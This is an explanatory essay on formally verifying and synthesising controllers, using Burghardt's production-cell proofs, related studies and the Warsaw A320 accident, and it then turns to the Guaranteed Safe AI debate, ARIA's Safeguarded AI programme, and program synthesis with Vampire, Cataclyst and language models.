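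The trigger drives the motor, the motor moves the arm, the arm changes the sensor reading, and the reading sets the trigger. This feedback loop passes through the machinery. The circuit itself has no feedback wire, so it is still a finite expression.

The theorem guarantees only that the arm has length D at some moment. It gives no time limit, because the extension axiom contains no speed. If the arm starts out longer than D, the theorem guarantees nothing. It also does not guarantee that the arm stays at D, since seven control inputs are still open and one of them retracts the arm. Read literally, the printed formula does not require t to come after t₀, so an arm that had length D an hour before t₀ would satisfy it. The theorem does not address collisions along the way either. An engineer who needs any of these guarantees has to state and prove it separately.

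### Why the machinery has to be in the proof

Without the extension axiom, the derivation could prove only that the motor runs whenever the reading is below D, a fact about the circuit that would hold even if the arm had jammed. Proving that the arm arrives requires an assumption about how arms move. Likewise, no property of the control signals alone implies that forged plates come out of the cell.

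When the guarantee is written as A(r) → S(r), this approach includes the mechanics in the assumptions A, so S can describe blanks and plates. A proof about the software alone has a shorter A, but its S can describe only signals, and someone then has to argue informally that the right signals lead to the right movements.

Another benefit is that the proof can produce requirements on the machines. In the arm derivation, the extension axiom applies only if D is at most the arm's maximum length. If the layout module had lacked that fact, the proof would have stopped with this inequality unproved, showing that the table must be within the arm's reach.

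Burghardt obtained several requirements in this way. The lines from the robot's turning centre to the press and to the start of the deposit belt must form a 90-degree angle. The magnets cannot turn by themselves, so a plate rotates exactly as much as the robot does, and at any other angle it would lie crooked on the belt. The table's upper position, arm 1 and the press's middle position must also be at the same height. Some conditions were optional but made the circuit simpler. For example, if the table is farther from the robot than the press is, arm 1 only has to retract on its way to the press, so the circuit doesn't need to handle extending it.

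A mechanical engineer would have known most of this without a formal proof. The proof adds a check, because it cannot be finished while such a condition is missing. Burghardt imagined that the customer would one day supply a formal description of the cell's task, the manufacturers would supply formal descriptions of their machines, and an engineer would derive the layout and the controller together.

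Burghardt did not fully follow this approach himself. Proving from first principles that no two machines collide would have required a full description of every machine's shape and path, and a proof for each pair, however far apart they stood. He judged this too much work and listed the possible collisions by hand, at the risk of forgetting one.

### What the failed proofs revealed

Two of the assumptions are so obvious that hardly anyone would think of writing them down.

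The first concerns the numbers used for time. The motor has to stop when the arm reaches length D, so there has to be a first moment at which it has done so. Suppose that time consists only of rational numbers (fractions), and that the arm reaches D when (t₂ − t₁)² = 2, where t₁ is the starting time. The exact moment is t₁ + √2, which is irrational because t₁ is rational. At every rational time after t₁ + √2, the arm is already past D, and there is always an earlier rational time at which this is also true. The controller therefore has no first moment at which to stop the motor.

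Burghardt solved this by adding the existence of a first moment to the axioms. The second property in the extension axiom states it by requiring that L stay below d until t₂. This property reappears as step 53 and completes the proof in step 57.

The second assumption is continuity. One safety requirement is that arm 1 may enter the press only when the press is in its middle position. Suppose the controller stops the arm at a certain distance from the press unless the press is in that position, and keeps the press there while the arm is any closer. Without the continuity assumption, the proof that this controller meets the requirement fails. The early axioms allowed the arm to be beyond that distance at one moment and inside the press at the next, without ever passing the point where the controller would stop it.

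To exclude this, the proof needs the intermediate value theorem from calculus, by which a quantity that changes continuously from one value to another takes every value in between. First-order logic has no built-in notion of a continuous function, so Burghardt added one instance of the theorem for each function that had to be continuous. The first versions of the specification lacked these assumptions, and he noticed this only when he analysed why his proof attempts had failed.

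Continuity also implies that, in the model, the arm in the worked example cannot overshoot. Suppose its length reached D and later exceeded it. By continuity, there would be a last moment at which the length was exactly D. After that moment the reading would stay above D, so the trigger would keep the motor off. But under another of Burghardt's axioms, the arm can grow longer only if it is extending at some point in between, so it could not have passed D. A real arm has momentum and may well coast slightly past D. The model assumes that a motor runs at full speed as soon as it starts, and Burghardt noted that reasoning about acceleration and braking would require differentiable functions.

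The second discovery has a practical consequence, even though no real arm jumps. Burghardt's circuit responds to the sensor at every instant, but a PLC reads it once per cycle, so the readings jump from one cycle to the next. A proof for a PLC would also need a limit on how far the arm can travel in one cycle.

### Shorter proofs with two new operators

Burghardt noticed that the same patterns recurred in these proofs, and he defined two logical operators to capture them. The ideas came from Unity, a language for parallel programs by K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra.

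- unt(t₀, P, Q), for "until", means that from t₀ on, P holds until Q becomes true, or forever if Q never does.
- ldt(t₀, P, Q), for "leads to", means that if P holds for long enough from t₀ on, Q will become true, and that there is a first moment at which it does.

Spelled out, ldt(t₀, P, Q) means that there is a t₁ ≥ t₀ such that

(if P holds throughout [t₀, t₁], then Q(t₁)) and Q is false throughout [t₀, t₁).

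(Burghardt's papers print the second interval with t₁ included. Q would then have to be false at the very moment when the first part may require it to be true, so this must be a misprint.)

The extension axiom now shrinks to ldt(t, "the arm extends", L ≥ d), for any d within the arm's reach, and the derivation shrinks to four steps:

1. ldt(t₀, "the arm extends", L ≥ D), from the new extension axiom.
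2. If c₁ is wired to trigger(s₁, D), then L < D implies that the arm extends.
3. ldt(t₀, L < D, L ≥ D), from steps 1 and 2.
4. L ≥ D at some time, from step 3 and a background theorem.

Step 3 replaces "the arm extends" with the stronger condition L < D. This is valid because anything that follows from P holding long enough also follows from a condition that implies P holding for that long.

The background theorem in step 4 is that ldt(t₀, not P, P) implies that P is true at some time from t₀ onwards. If the absence of P leads to P, then P will come about. Many simple controllers work this way, pushing until they reach the target. Once proved, the theorem applies to a rotating robot or a rising table. The new derivation also rules out an arrival in the past, but its conclusion is L ≥ D, where the original derivation had L = D.

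The operators can also be nested. Burghardt wrote, for example, that when a blank is in the press, moving the press up leads to a state in which moving it down leads to the blank being forged. Such a chain describes the steps of a process as a state diagram does, but in continuous time.

### From one arm to the whole robot

The robot was the hardest machine to control because its arms turn together. *Formale Entwicklung einer Steuerung für eine Fertigungszelle mit SYSYFOS* (Burghardt, 1996), the full German account of the study, divides the robot's work into four phases. In phase 1, arm 1 carries a blank from the table to the press, and in phase 2, arm 2 carries a plate from the press to the deposit belt. In phases 3 and 4, the arms return empty. The two carrying phases may overlap, and so may the two returning phases, but a carrying phase must never overlap with a returning phase because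 they turn the robot in opposite directions.

Each phase has its own circuit module. In the module for phase 1, a start signal sets a flip-flop, and the magnet holds the blank as long as the flip-flop is on. One trigger retracts the arm while it is longer than the distance from the robot to the press. Another turns the robot while its angle is still short of the press. When neither movement is needed, the flip-flop turns off and the magnet releases the blank into the press. The circuit amounts to two copies of the one-arm controller (one reversed, for retracting) plus one bit of memory.

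Burghardt concluded that synthesis could not construct the robot's circuit, which combines the modules, so he wrote it down in advance as four equations and verified it. Module 1 may start only if modules 3 and 4 are inactive, and module 3 may start only if modules 1 and 2 are inactive, so the outputs of modules 1 and 3 depend on each other. Written as a single expression, this circuit would never end, and unification as the method uses it produces only finite expressions.

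This is a harder limit than the one Burghardt conceded for the whole study, that the proof goals gave few hints about which part to insert. Even the one-arm derivation relies on some foresight. Nothing in step 54 points to a trigger, since any part with an output could supply c₁. Step 55 sets the threshold to D, but the reason for that value becomes clear only when step 57 uses step 53. He ran large parts of the proofs forwards, from known facts to the goal, because pieces of forward proofs were easier to reuse, whereas real synthesis works backwards from the goal.

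### The tool and the effort

Burghardt carried out the proofs with Sysyfos, a prototype written in Prolog. The user picks two formulas, marks the parts to match and names a rule. Sysyfos then computes the result, simplifies it and stores it under a number together with the circuit built so far. The user has to find the proof, but Sysyfos carries out each step correctly as long as its code has no errors. It can also replay an earlier proof after small changes to the specification. For replay, it refers to axioms by fixed names because their numbers may change between sessions.

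The first subproof covered moving a blank from the table into the press. It took 210 steps, without unt or ldt, and about one to two person-weeks. A later proof of similar size took one to two person-days, mainly because Burghardt had learned where continuity assumptions belonged. He warned that the figures are rough because he was still extending Sysyfos while using it. They show that practice helps, but they come from one person and two proofs, so they can't be used to predict how long a newcomer would need for another plant.

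According to Burghardt, a modified cell needs a new proof, and little of the old one can be reused without the two operators. With them, he expected the general theorems to be reusable and the remaining work to be modest. In either case, he thought it would take far more effort than reconfiguring an ordinary object-oriented control program.

### The same cell in Lustre and KIV

In *Lustre*, Holenderski (1995) presents a controller written in the language of that name, which is designed for programs that react to inputs in regular cycles. The controller uses only true-or-false data, so it has finitely many states, and a program called Lesar could check it automatically. Lesar verified every safety requirement in the task description, and Holenderski reports that the development was fairly quick and easy. Judged by the requirements alone, this is the better result, with less work and no proof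 steps to find by hand.

Such a model is limited in what it can express. A controller that works only with true-or-false data cannot calculate with the length of an arm. It has to receive "the arm is at the table" as a ready-made signal, so the check does not show that the arm ever reaches the table. Burghardt likewise wrote that this approach covers only what can be formulated as a property of an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states.

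*Specification and Verification of Distributed Technical Systems with Central Control* (Schellhorn, 1994) uses KIV, an interactive system for proving programs correct. Schellhorn modeled the cell as a set of devices that change state whenever an event occurs. The model has 611 axioms and about 340 million possible states. The controller is a 160-line program in a Pascal-like language that computes which commands to send when one of 26 sensor events arrives. Schellhorn also added a photocell at the end of the feed belt, which the task description did not yet include, because the controller could not otherwise detect when a blank had moved onto the table.

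The liveness proof took 1,316 steps, 81 of them by hand, and about two weeks. "Liveness" here means that the cell never comes to a complete standstill, which doesn't guarantee that every blank is forged. While working on the proof, Schellhorn found that a controller following the task description's sequence for the robot exactly would get stuck if there were only one blank in the cell. Arm 1 would pick up the blank from the table, and the robot would then wait for arm 2 to fetch a forged plate from an empty press. The proof holds only for one to six plates, because a cell with all seven places full cannot move anything. Altogether, Schellhorn found about 30 errors, most of them conditions missing from the invariants.

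The safety proof split into 51 cases that took about a day each, and Schellhorn completed 11 of them. The safety condition also seems to contain a mistake. As printed in the main text, the clause that should keep the press from crushing the arms covers arm 1 twice and omits arm 2. Schellhorn thought that automatic checking like Holenderski's would suit a finite model better, and that interactive proof would become worthwhile again if the belts could hold any number of plates.

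The KIV model also assumes what Burghardt's one-arm derivation proves. When the KIV controller tells the crane to move to the feed belt, the crane stops there by itself and reports its arrival. Schellhorn also assumed that the controller reacts before anything moves significantly. The three studies therefore prove different theorems about the same cell, so they can't be ranked by how many requirements each one proved. In *Formal Development of a Production Cell in Focus*, Fuchs and Philipps chose to prove that every part entering the cell leaves it again, and left some of the safety requirements unproved.

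A proved design must also be turned into executable code before it can control the cell. Garavel and Serwe found only five earlier studies whose method could generate such code from the specification. Borger and Mearelli (1997), in *Integrating ASMs into the Software Development Life Cycle*, refined an abstract model by hand into a C++ program of about 1,000 lines and tested it extensively on FZI's simulator of the cell. Garavel and Serwe report that most of the original specifications are no longer available, which makes a precise comparison difficult.

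Burghardt suggested combining the strengths of his approach with those of Holenderski's as a question for further research, but did not try it. Chains of ldt would describe the cell as an automaton, and only automaton properties would matter at that level. One level down, proofs with continuous time would show that the real arms, belts and press carry out each transition.

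## What a specification can leave out

A proof about the production cell relates formulas to other formulas. It cannot include what the customer wants from the cell, which exists only as sentences, drawings and expectations. Burghardt therefore considered the step from the informal description to the formal specification the most critical for correctness, because nobody can verify it mathematically.

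An engineer can check a formal specification by asking a colleague to formalise the same description independently, then trying to prove that the two versions are equivalent. This is useful because it exposes sentences that the two people translated differently. But the colleague's version is also a formal text, and nothing proves that it matches the description. If both people overlooked the same danger, the equivalence proof will not reveal it.

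Errors can also enter through the symbols, which have no meaning within the proof. Burghardt defined them in a plain-language glossary. One rule allows the press to close only when inside(t) is false. If an electrician wires the sensor so that inside(t) is true when the arm is outside, every step of the proof is still valid, but the press closes on the arm.

### A goal that an empty cell can meet

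Burghardt's production goal, that an unforged blank on the feed belt eventually lies forged on the deposit belt, can be written as

∀b ∀t ((unforged(b, t) ∧ feed(b, t)) → ∃t′ ≥ t (forged(b, t′) ∧ deposit(b, t′))).

In a cell without blanks, the "if" part is never true, so even a controller that does nothing satisfies the formula. A proof of this is valid but vacuous, meaning that the statement is too weak, or the assumptions are too strong, for the result to be useful.

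An implication is a risky goal whenever the controller can make its "if" clause false. When the crane counted as part of the cell, the cell supplied its own blanks, so a design that kept the belt empty met the goal. Burghardt therefore treated the crane as a separate consumer. The formula above is still true of an empty cell, but the blanks now come from outside the part that has to forge them, so that part's controller cannot meet the goal by keeping them away.

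Contradictory assumptions are more harmful, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Even a misprint can introduce one. The misprint in Burghardt's definition of ldt ("leads to") makes Q false up to and including t₁, the moment when Q should become true.

Under the printed version, if the arm starts no longer than D, the extension axiom implies that its length is below D at every moment from t₀ through t₁. The trigger runs the motor whenever the length is below D, so the arm extends the whole time. By the same axiom, it has reached D at t₁. The arm is therefore both shorter than D and not shorter than D at t₁, and from this contradiction a prover can derive any conclusion, including that the arm arrives and that it never arrives. Burghardt's four-step derivation still goes through unchanged, so someone who read only the proof would not notice the contradiction.

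### Rules that nobody wrote down

The informal requirements Burghardt worked from lacked the rule that the feed belt may deliver a blank only when the rotary table is empty, so a controller could obey every rule and still push one blank onto another. Lindner's published list forbids putting blanks on a loaded table. It has 21 safety rules, whereas Burghardt refers to nine by number, though some of the additional rules may only split earlier ones. Lindner thanks several contributors for finding errors and inconsistencies in earlier versions but does not say who found which.

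Attempting the proof does not reveal a missing requirement, because the omission leaves less to prove and makes the proof shorter. A missing assumption does stop the proof, which is how Burghardt noticed that he had forgotten to assume continuity.

The collision rules had a similar weakness. Burghardt's safety goal was "Never any damage occurs". To prove it, he needed a statement of what damage involves, and for this he listed the dangerous combinations K₁ to Kₘ, such as an arm inside a closing press:

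∀t (damage(t) → K₁(t) ∨ K₂(t) ∨ … ∨ Kₘ(t)).

A specification can list the combinations of conditions that cause damage and assume that damage occurs only through one of them. A proof that excludes every listed combination then concludes that damage never occurs. If the list omits a combination that causes damage, the assumption is false, but the proof still reaches the same conclusion, so the theorem appears to guarantee more than it does.

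Burghardt could have derived the collisions from the machines' geometry, but rejected this as too much work. By Burghardt's count, n machines need n(n − 1) proofs. The cell has six machines (two belts, the table, the robot, the press and the crane), so it would need 30 proofs, or 15 if one proof is enough for each pair. A line with 20 machines would need 380, or 190 with one proof per pair.

### The Warsaw landing of 1993

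On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 flying as Lufthansa 2904 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and a pilot and a passenger died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), which Peter Ladkin transcribed at the University of Bielefeld (1996).

An airliner slows down after touchdown with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, and the A320's automatic system kept them locked until its sensors indicated a landing. For the spoilers, "on ground" meant

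(both main landing-gear struts compressed) or (wheel speed above 72 knots on both main gears).

Compressing a strut took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The reversers depended on the struts alone.

The crew had received warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. They flew about 20 knots faster than usual and banked to the right to counter a crosswind. They also had a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots. The right gear touched the 2,800-metre runway 770 metres from its start, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the plane had neither spoilers nor reversers, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, started about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The plane left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

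The investigators found the aircraft serviceable and reported that its braking systems started when their conditions became true. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* says that the left leg had not compressed "to the extent understood by the aircraft computer as the actual landing". So the logic seems to have worked as its designers specified, and the fault was in their definition of "on ground". They wanted the spoilers to stay closed in the air and to open promptly on the runway. A proof that the condition kept the spoilers closed in the air would have succeeded, but the condition did not ensure that they would open promptly when a plane landed on one leg.

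The rule was one of several factors. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and judged that abandoning the landing had been justified and still possible. It said the design features and the operations manual's lack of information about longer landing distances had affected the crew's actions.

### What each remedy can catch

Comparing each axiom individually with its plain sentence, as Burghardt intended, catches mistranslations. For example, a reader comparing Schellhorn's printed safety condition with the sentence "no robot arm is inside" would have a good chance of noticing that the condition leaves out arm 2. But this check can't reveal a missing rule, because there is no formula to read, and it can miss a contradiction, which may arise only from several axioms together. The Warsaw condition might well have passed this check too, since compressed struts are a sensible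 sign of a landing.

To check whether a proof is vacuous, a tool can search for a run in which all the assumptions hold and the "if" part of the goal is true. One such run rules out this kind of vacuity. The tool can also try to prove "false" from the assumptions, which would have exposed the misprinted ldt. If it finds no proof, the assumptions may still contradict each other, unless the tool has exhausted every possibility. A vacuity check would have found nothing wrong with the Warsaw specification or the one with the missing table rule, because neither was vacuous.

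Someone watching a simulation of the cell would recognise one blank landing on another as a fault, even if no rule forbade it. Burghardt's specification cannot be run because it describes results but not how to reach them, so simulation is possible only once there is a controller. It also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recommend varying those conditions at random, and they give an example of what can still go wrong. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, as long as its surroundings stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold.

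In a hazard analysis, the engineer starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes, often with a fault tree, a diagram that joins causes by "and" and "or". For the accident "the spoilers stay shut on the runway", the A320's rule gives two causes joined by "and": at least one strut is uncompressed, and at least one main gear has slow wheels. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². If each cause occurred in one landing in a thousand (an invented rate), this would give one in a million. But a left gear that is still off the runway has both an uncompressed strut and slow wheels, so the causes are not independent and the true figure could be close to one in a thousand. Drawing the tree would at least have raised the question of independence, but the method doesn't help with accidents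 that nobody thinks to start from.

Each of the four classes of safety rule for the cell rests on a general principle, such as keeping blanks apart. The missing table rule follows from that principle, so a systematic derivation should have produced it. But such a derivation takes a lot of work, as the collision proofs show. Lindner asserts that his rules suffice to prevent dropped and crowded blanks, but does not prove it. People also choose the principles, which can be incomplete too. All four concern machines and blanks, so they don't cover a person who reaches into the cell.

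### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this kind of guarantee from single machines to advanced AI. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It serves as the plant model, but may have to cover people or whole economies. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

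Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything that people might want, in all contexts). Burghardt's would belong at level 3, which covers hand-written formulas for a limited set of properties that are fairly easy to express. They describe writing such specifications as routine in controller design. Writing specifications is much harder in open-ended settings. Forbidding a chatbot to give "harmful" advice, for instance, would require a very detailed model of the world, because many kinds of facts can determine whether advice does harm.

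Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone will write adequate world models soon. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes and answers his objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson argues that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and that the proofs would also need detailed data about the world's starting state. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers had a formal guarantee that the landing computer's software was free of internal design errors, but no proof that the rover would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is harsher about proofs in biology, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally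 verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, it may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and some things it can't. A proof that holds for the model therefore also holds for the system. The assumption that the press's arm arrives "within two seconds" is another example, since it is true whether the motor is new or worn.

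The proof may also exclude harmless actions. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, which avoids simulating a whole body. She concedes that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that sound and non-vacuous approximations are feasible "risible", and another comment there asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. The difficulty is real, because a model that allows people to do anything is sound, but hardly any useful action will pass a proof based on it.

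Dickson also takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé answers that the specification may itself contain probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

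(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Under this formula, the guaranteed probability falls quickly as the number of cycles grows. For a controller that runs 100 cycles a second, with ε at one in a million, it is about 70% after an hour (360,000 cycles) and about 0.02% after a day. This is only a lower bound, so the plant may do far better, but a useful guarantee over months needs an extremely small ε. The proof cannot establish ε, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence.

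Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them.

Ammann would add a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a more cautious mode when they diverge. One commenter thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can check whether some of them still hold. A monitor would not have helped in Warsaw, though, because the sensors there presumably reported the state of the struts and wheels correctly.

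The two sides disagree less about scope than their tone suggests. Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not think it promising for chatbots. By that standard, most industrial plants are well suited to it.

The specification is still a weak point there, and Ammann accepts that most approaches to AI safety share this weakness. She suggests, among other things, having narrow AI systems search for surprising consequences of a draft specification. Given the early rules for the production cell, such a system might produce a run that obeys all of them and ends with two blanks on the table. An engineer would still have to look at the run and recognise that something was wrong.

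### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

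Dalrymple explained the first change of plan in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* on 28 November 2025. ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities. The programme's toolkit had focused narrowly on controlling cyber-physical systems, in which software runs physical equipment. It would now also cover software and hardware verification, among other things. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. He expected AI to change society sooner than he had once thought, and information technology gives much faster feedback than physical equipment.

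ARIA then dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Existing projects could run to their scheduled end. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, which gives some idea of the groundwork a world model needs.

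In May 2026, Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis. ARIA had moved £18 million from training AI models to the toolkit. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Cyber-physical control remains a later target, and industrial process control is listed as a possible application.

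None of these reasons is that world models or specifications proved too hard to write, so the change does not confirm Dickson's objection. But it postpones the demonstrations on physical systems that could have tested that objection.

The revised plan also gives specifications more attention. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. These belong to the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on but does not check. The programme is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so they can judge whether a specification matches what they want.

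## Finding the proof: theorem provers and language models

Even with a good specification, someone has to find the proof. Burghardt chose every step of his proof by hand, including 210 steps for a single subproof. Machines can now do much of this search. The theorem prover Vampire derives small programs by itself, using a method that directly extends Manna and Waldinger's. Language models write much larger programs together with their proofs, and a checker accepts or rejects the result.

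### Why the search is hard

If ten steps were possible at every point (an invented figure), the seven-step derivation of the one-arm controller would be one of ten million sequences, and the 210-step subproof would be one of 10²¹⁰. Restrictions such as the polarity strategy greatly reduce these numbers, but some difficulties remain under any strategy.

Validity in first-order logic is only semi-decidable. A prover that works through all derivations systematically will eventually find a proof of any valid sentence, but it may run forever if the sentence is not valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell the two cases apart. If a prover has run for an hour without a result, the user doesn't know whether it needs more time or no proof exists.

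In program synthesis, a specification can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose an engineer specifies a program that takes any whole number n ≥ 0 and returns a whole number z with z² = n. No such z exists for n = 2, so the theorem is false, but the prover keeps searching for a proof instead of reporting the mistake. A second tool that looks for counterexamples at the same time would soon find n = 2. Such a tool helps less when a specification fails only after a long sequence of events, as can happen with controllers.

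Induction adds a different difficulty, because the prover may have to invent a stronger statement than the one it was given and prove that instead. Let s(n) be the sum of the first n odd numbers, so that s(0) = 0 and s(n + 1) = s(n) + 2n + 1. To prove by induction that s(n) is always a square, the prover assumes that s(n) = k² for some k and must show that k² + 2n + 1 is also a square. This would follow if k were n, since n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², but the assumption doesn't include k = n, so the proof fails at this step.

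The solution is to prove the stronger claim s(n) = n². This also makes the assumption stronger, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)² completes the proof. The expression n² does not occur in the original claim, so a prover cannot find it just by matching the formulas it starts with. Manna and Waldinger's division example avoided this problem because the original goal happened to recur unchanged. Proofs about controllers often need the same kind of invention, as with the conditions missing from Schellhorn's invariants.

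### Reading programs off proofs in Vampire

Vampire is an automatic prover for first-order logic. In *Program Synthesis in Saturation*, Hozzová, Kovács and colleagues (2024) added about 1,100 lines of code to make it produce programs. The specification has the form "for all x there is a y such that F(x, y)".

Vampire proves a theorem by refuting its negation. It assumes that some input has no output that works, then computes consequences of this assumption until two of them contradict each other. This process is called saturation. Vampire writes every statement as a clause, a list of alternatives joined by "or".

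To recover a program from the refutation, Vampire adds an answer literal, ans(y), to the negated specification. The literal records whatever the proof substitutes for y, as the output column of a tableau does, but plays no part in the reasoning. The idea goes back to Green's question-answering work of the 1960s. If Vampire derives a clause containing only ans(r), then r is a correct output.

Often the clause has the form "C or ans(r)", which means r is correct whenever C is false. If a computer can evaluate both C and r, Vampire records the branch "if not C then r". It then deletes the answer literal and continues with C as a new fact, so the search moves on to the inputs the branch does not cover. When Vampire derives a contradiction, the recorded branches cover every case, and it joins them into one program.

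Take the larger of two integers a and b, which a controller might need in order to act on the hotter of two thermometers. The output y must satisfy y ≥ a, y ≥ b and (y = a or y = b). A derivation can run like this:

| Clause | Obtained from | Branch recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. y < a or y < b or y ≠ a or ans(y) | negated specification | |
| 2. y < a or y < b or y ≠ b or ans(y) | negated specification | |
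| 3. a < b or ans(a) | clause 1 with y = a | if not (a < b) then a |
| 4. a < b | clause 3 without its answer | |
| 5. b < a or ans(b) | clause 2 with y = b | if not (b < a) then b |
| 6. b < a | clause 5 without its answer | |
| 7. contradiction | clauses 4 and 6 | |

The program is "if not (a < b) then a else b". The last branch needs no test because the contradiction shows that no other case remains.

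Users can also mark symbols as uncomputable, so that the proof can use them but the program cannot. Manna and Waldinger's restriction to primitives had the same purpose.

Vampire enforces the restriction while it matches formulas. Suppose it has to match the output variable y with f(g(x)), where f is computable and g is not. Ordinary unification would put g into the program. Vampire instead replaces y with f(z), where z is a new variable, and adds the condition z = g(x), which the proof must later establish for some computable z.

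One example by Hozzová and colleagues comes from group theory, the algebra of operations that can be undone. Here x * y is the combination of x and y, i(x) is the inverse of x, and e is the neutral element, so x * i(x) = e. The task is to find z such that z * (i(x) * i(y)) = e. The trivial answer is i(i(x) * i(y)). Marking i as uncomputable rules out that answer, and Vampire then found y * x in 0.03 seconds.

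In another example, x * y differs from y * x, and the task is to find an element z with z * z ≠ e. Vampire took 13 seconds. The program printed in the paper is wrong, but the error is probably in the write-up and not in Vampire, because the variables were apparently renamed in one branch and not in the others. For the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, with x a reflection and y a rotation by 120 degrees, the printed program returns x, but reflecting twice changes nothing, so x * x = e. The last two branches should read "if e = y * (x * (y * x)) then y else y * x". Running a proof checker on the printed program would have caught the error.

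Hozzová and colleagues also compared Vampire with cvc5, a solver that can search for programs built from a given grammar. Each had five minutes to synthesize a program that finds the largest of n integers.

| n | Vampire (seconds) | cvc5 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 1 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 13 | 88 |
| 23 | 215 | 257 |

Both tools timed out on more than 23 integers. Vampire was faster for most sizes, but its running time grew about sixteenfold between 20 and 23 integers. A programmer would write a short loop that works for any number of integers.

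The 2024 method covers only programs without recursion, so it cannot produce that loop or even the division program of 1978. Hozzová and colleagues suggested saturation with induction as a way to overcome this limit, and Vampire's developers have since taken that approach. Induction steps in the proof supply the recursive calls, much as they do in the tableau.

### Recursive programs from sketches

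Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties*, get recursive programs by asking the user for more help. Their tool, Cataclyst, takes a specification that may mix "for all" and "for some", together with a sketch, which is a program with holes. For a function that inserts a number x into a list xs, the sketch might be

insert(x, xs) = if h₁ then h₂ else cons(h₃, insert(h₄, h₅)),

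where cons puts an element in front of a list. A grammar limits what may go into each hole. The user also supplies a quantity that has to shrink with every recursive call, such as the length of the list, and this does the job of the well-founded ordering in the tableau.

Cataclyst fills the holes with candidate expressions and looks for an input on which the resulting program fails. It generalises each failure into a constraint on the program text, which rules out many other candidates before it builds them. When it finds no failing input, it passes the program to a theorem prover, ACL2s. Cataclyst solved 59 of 60 test problems in at most two minutes each, whereas a collection of existing tools solved 30. All 59 programs have been proved correct, 39 of them fully automatically.

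The insertion example shows again how much depends on the specification. The specification required that inserting an element must not remove any others, and that inserting 3 into (1 2) must give (1 2 3). The resulting program puts the new element at the end of the list. This meets the specification, but it doesn't keep a list sorted, since inserting 1 into (2 3) gives (2 3 1).

Cataclyst guesses a program and proves it afterwards, so it is not a deductive method in Manna and Waldinger's sense.

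### Language models that write program and proof

Language models also guess first, but with much less help. A model reads the formal specification and writes a program, along with invariants, lemmas and proof steps meant to prove it correct. A checker then accepts the result or returns error messages. If it returns errors, the model tries again.

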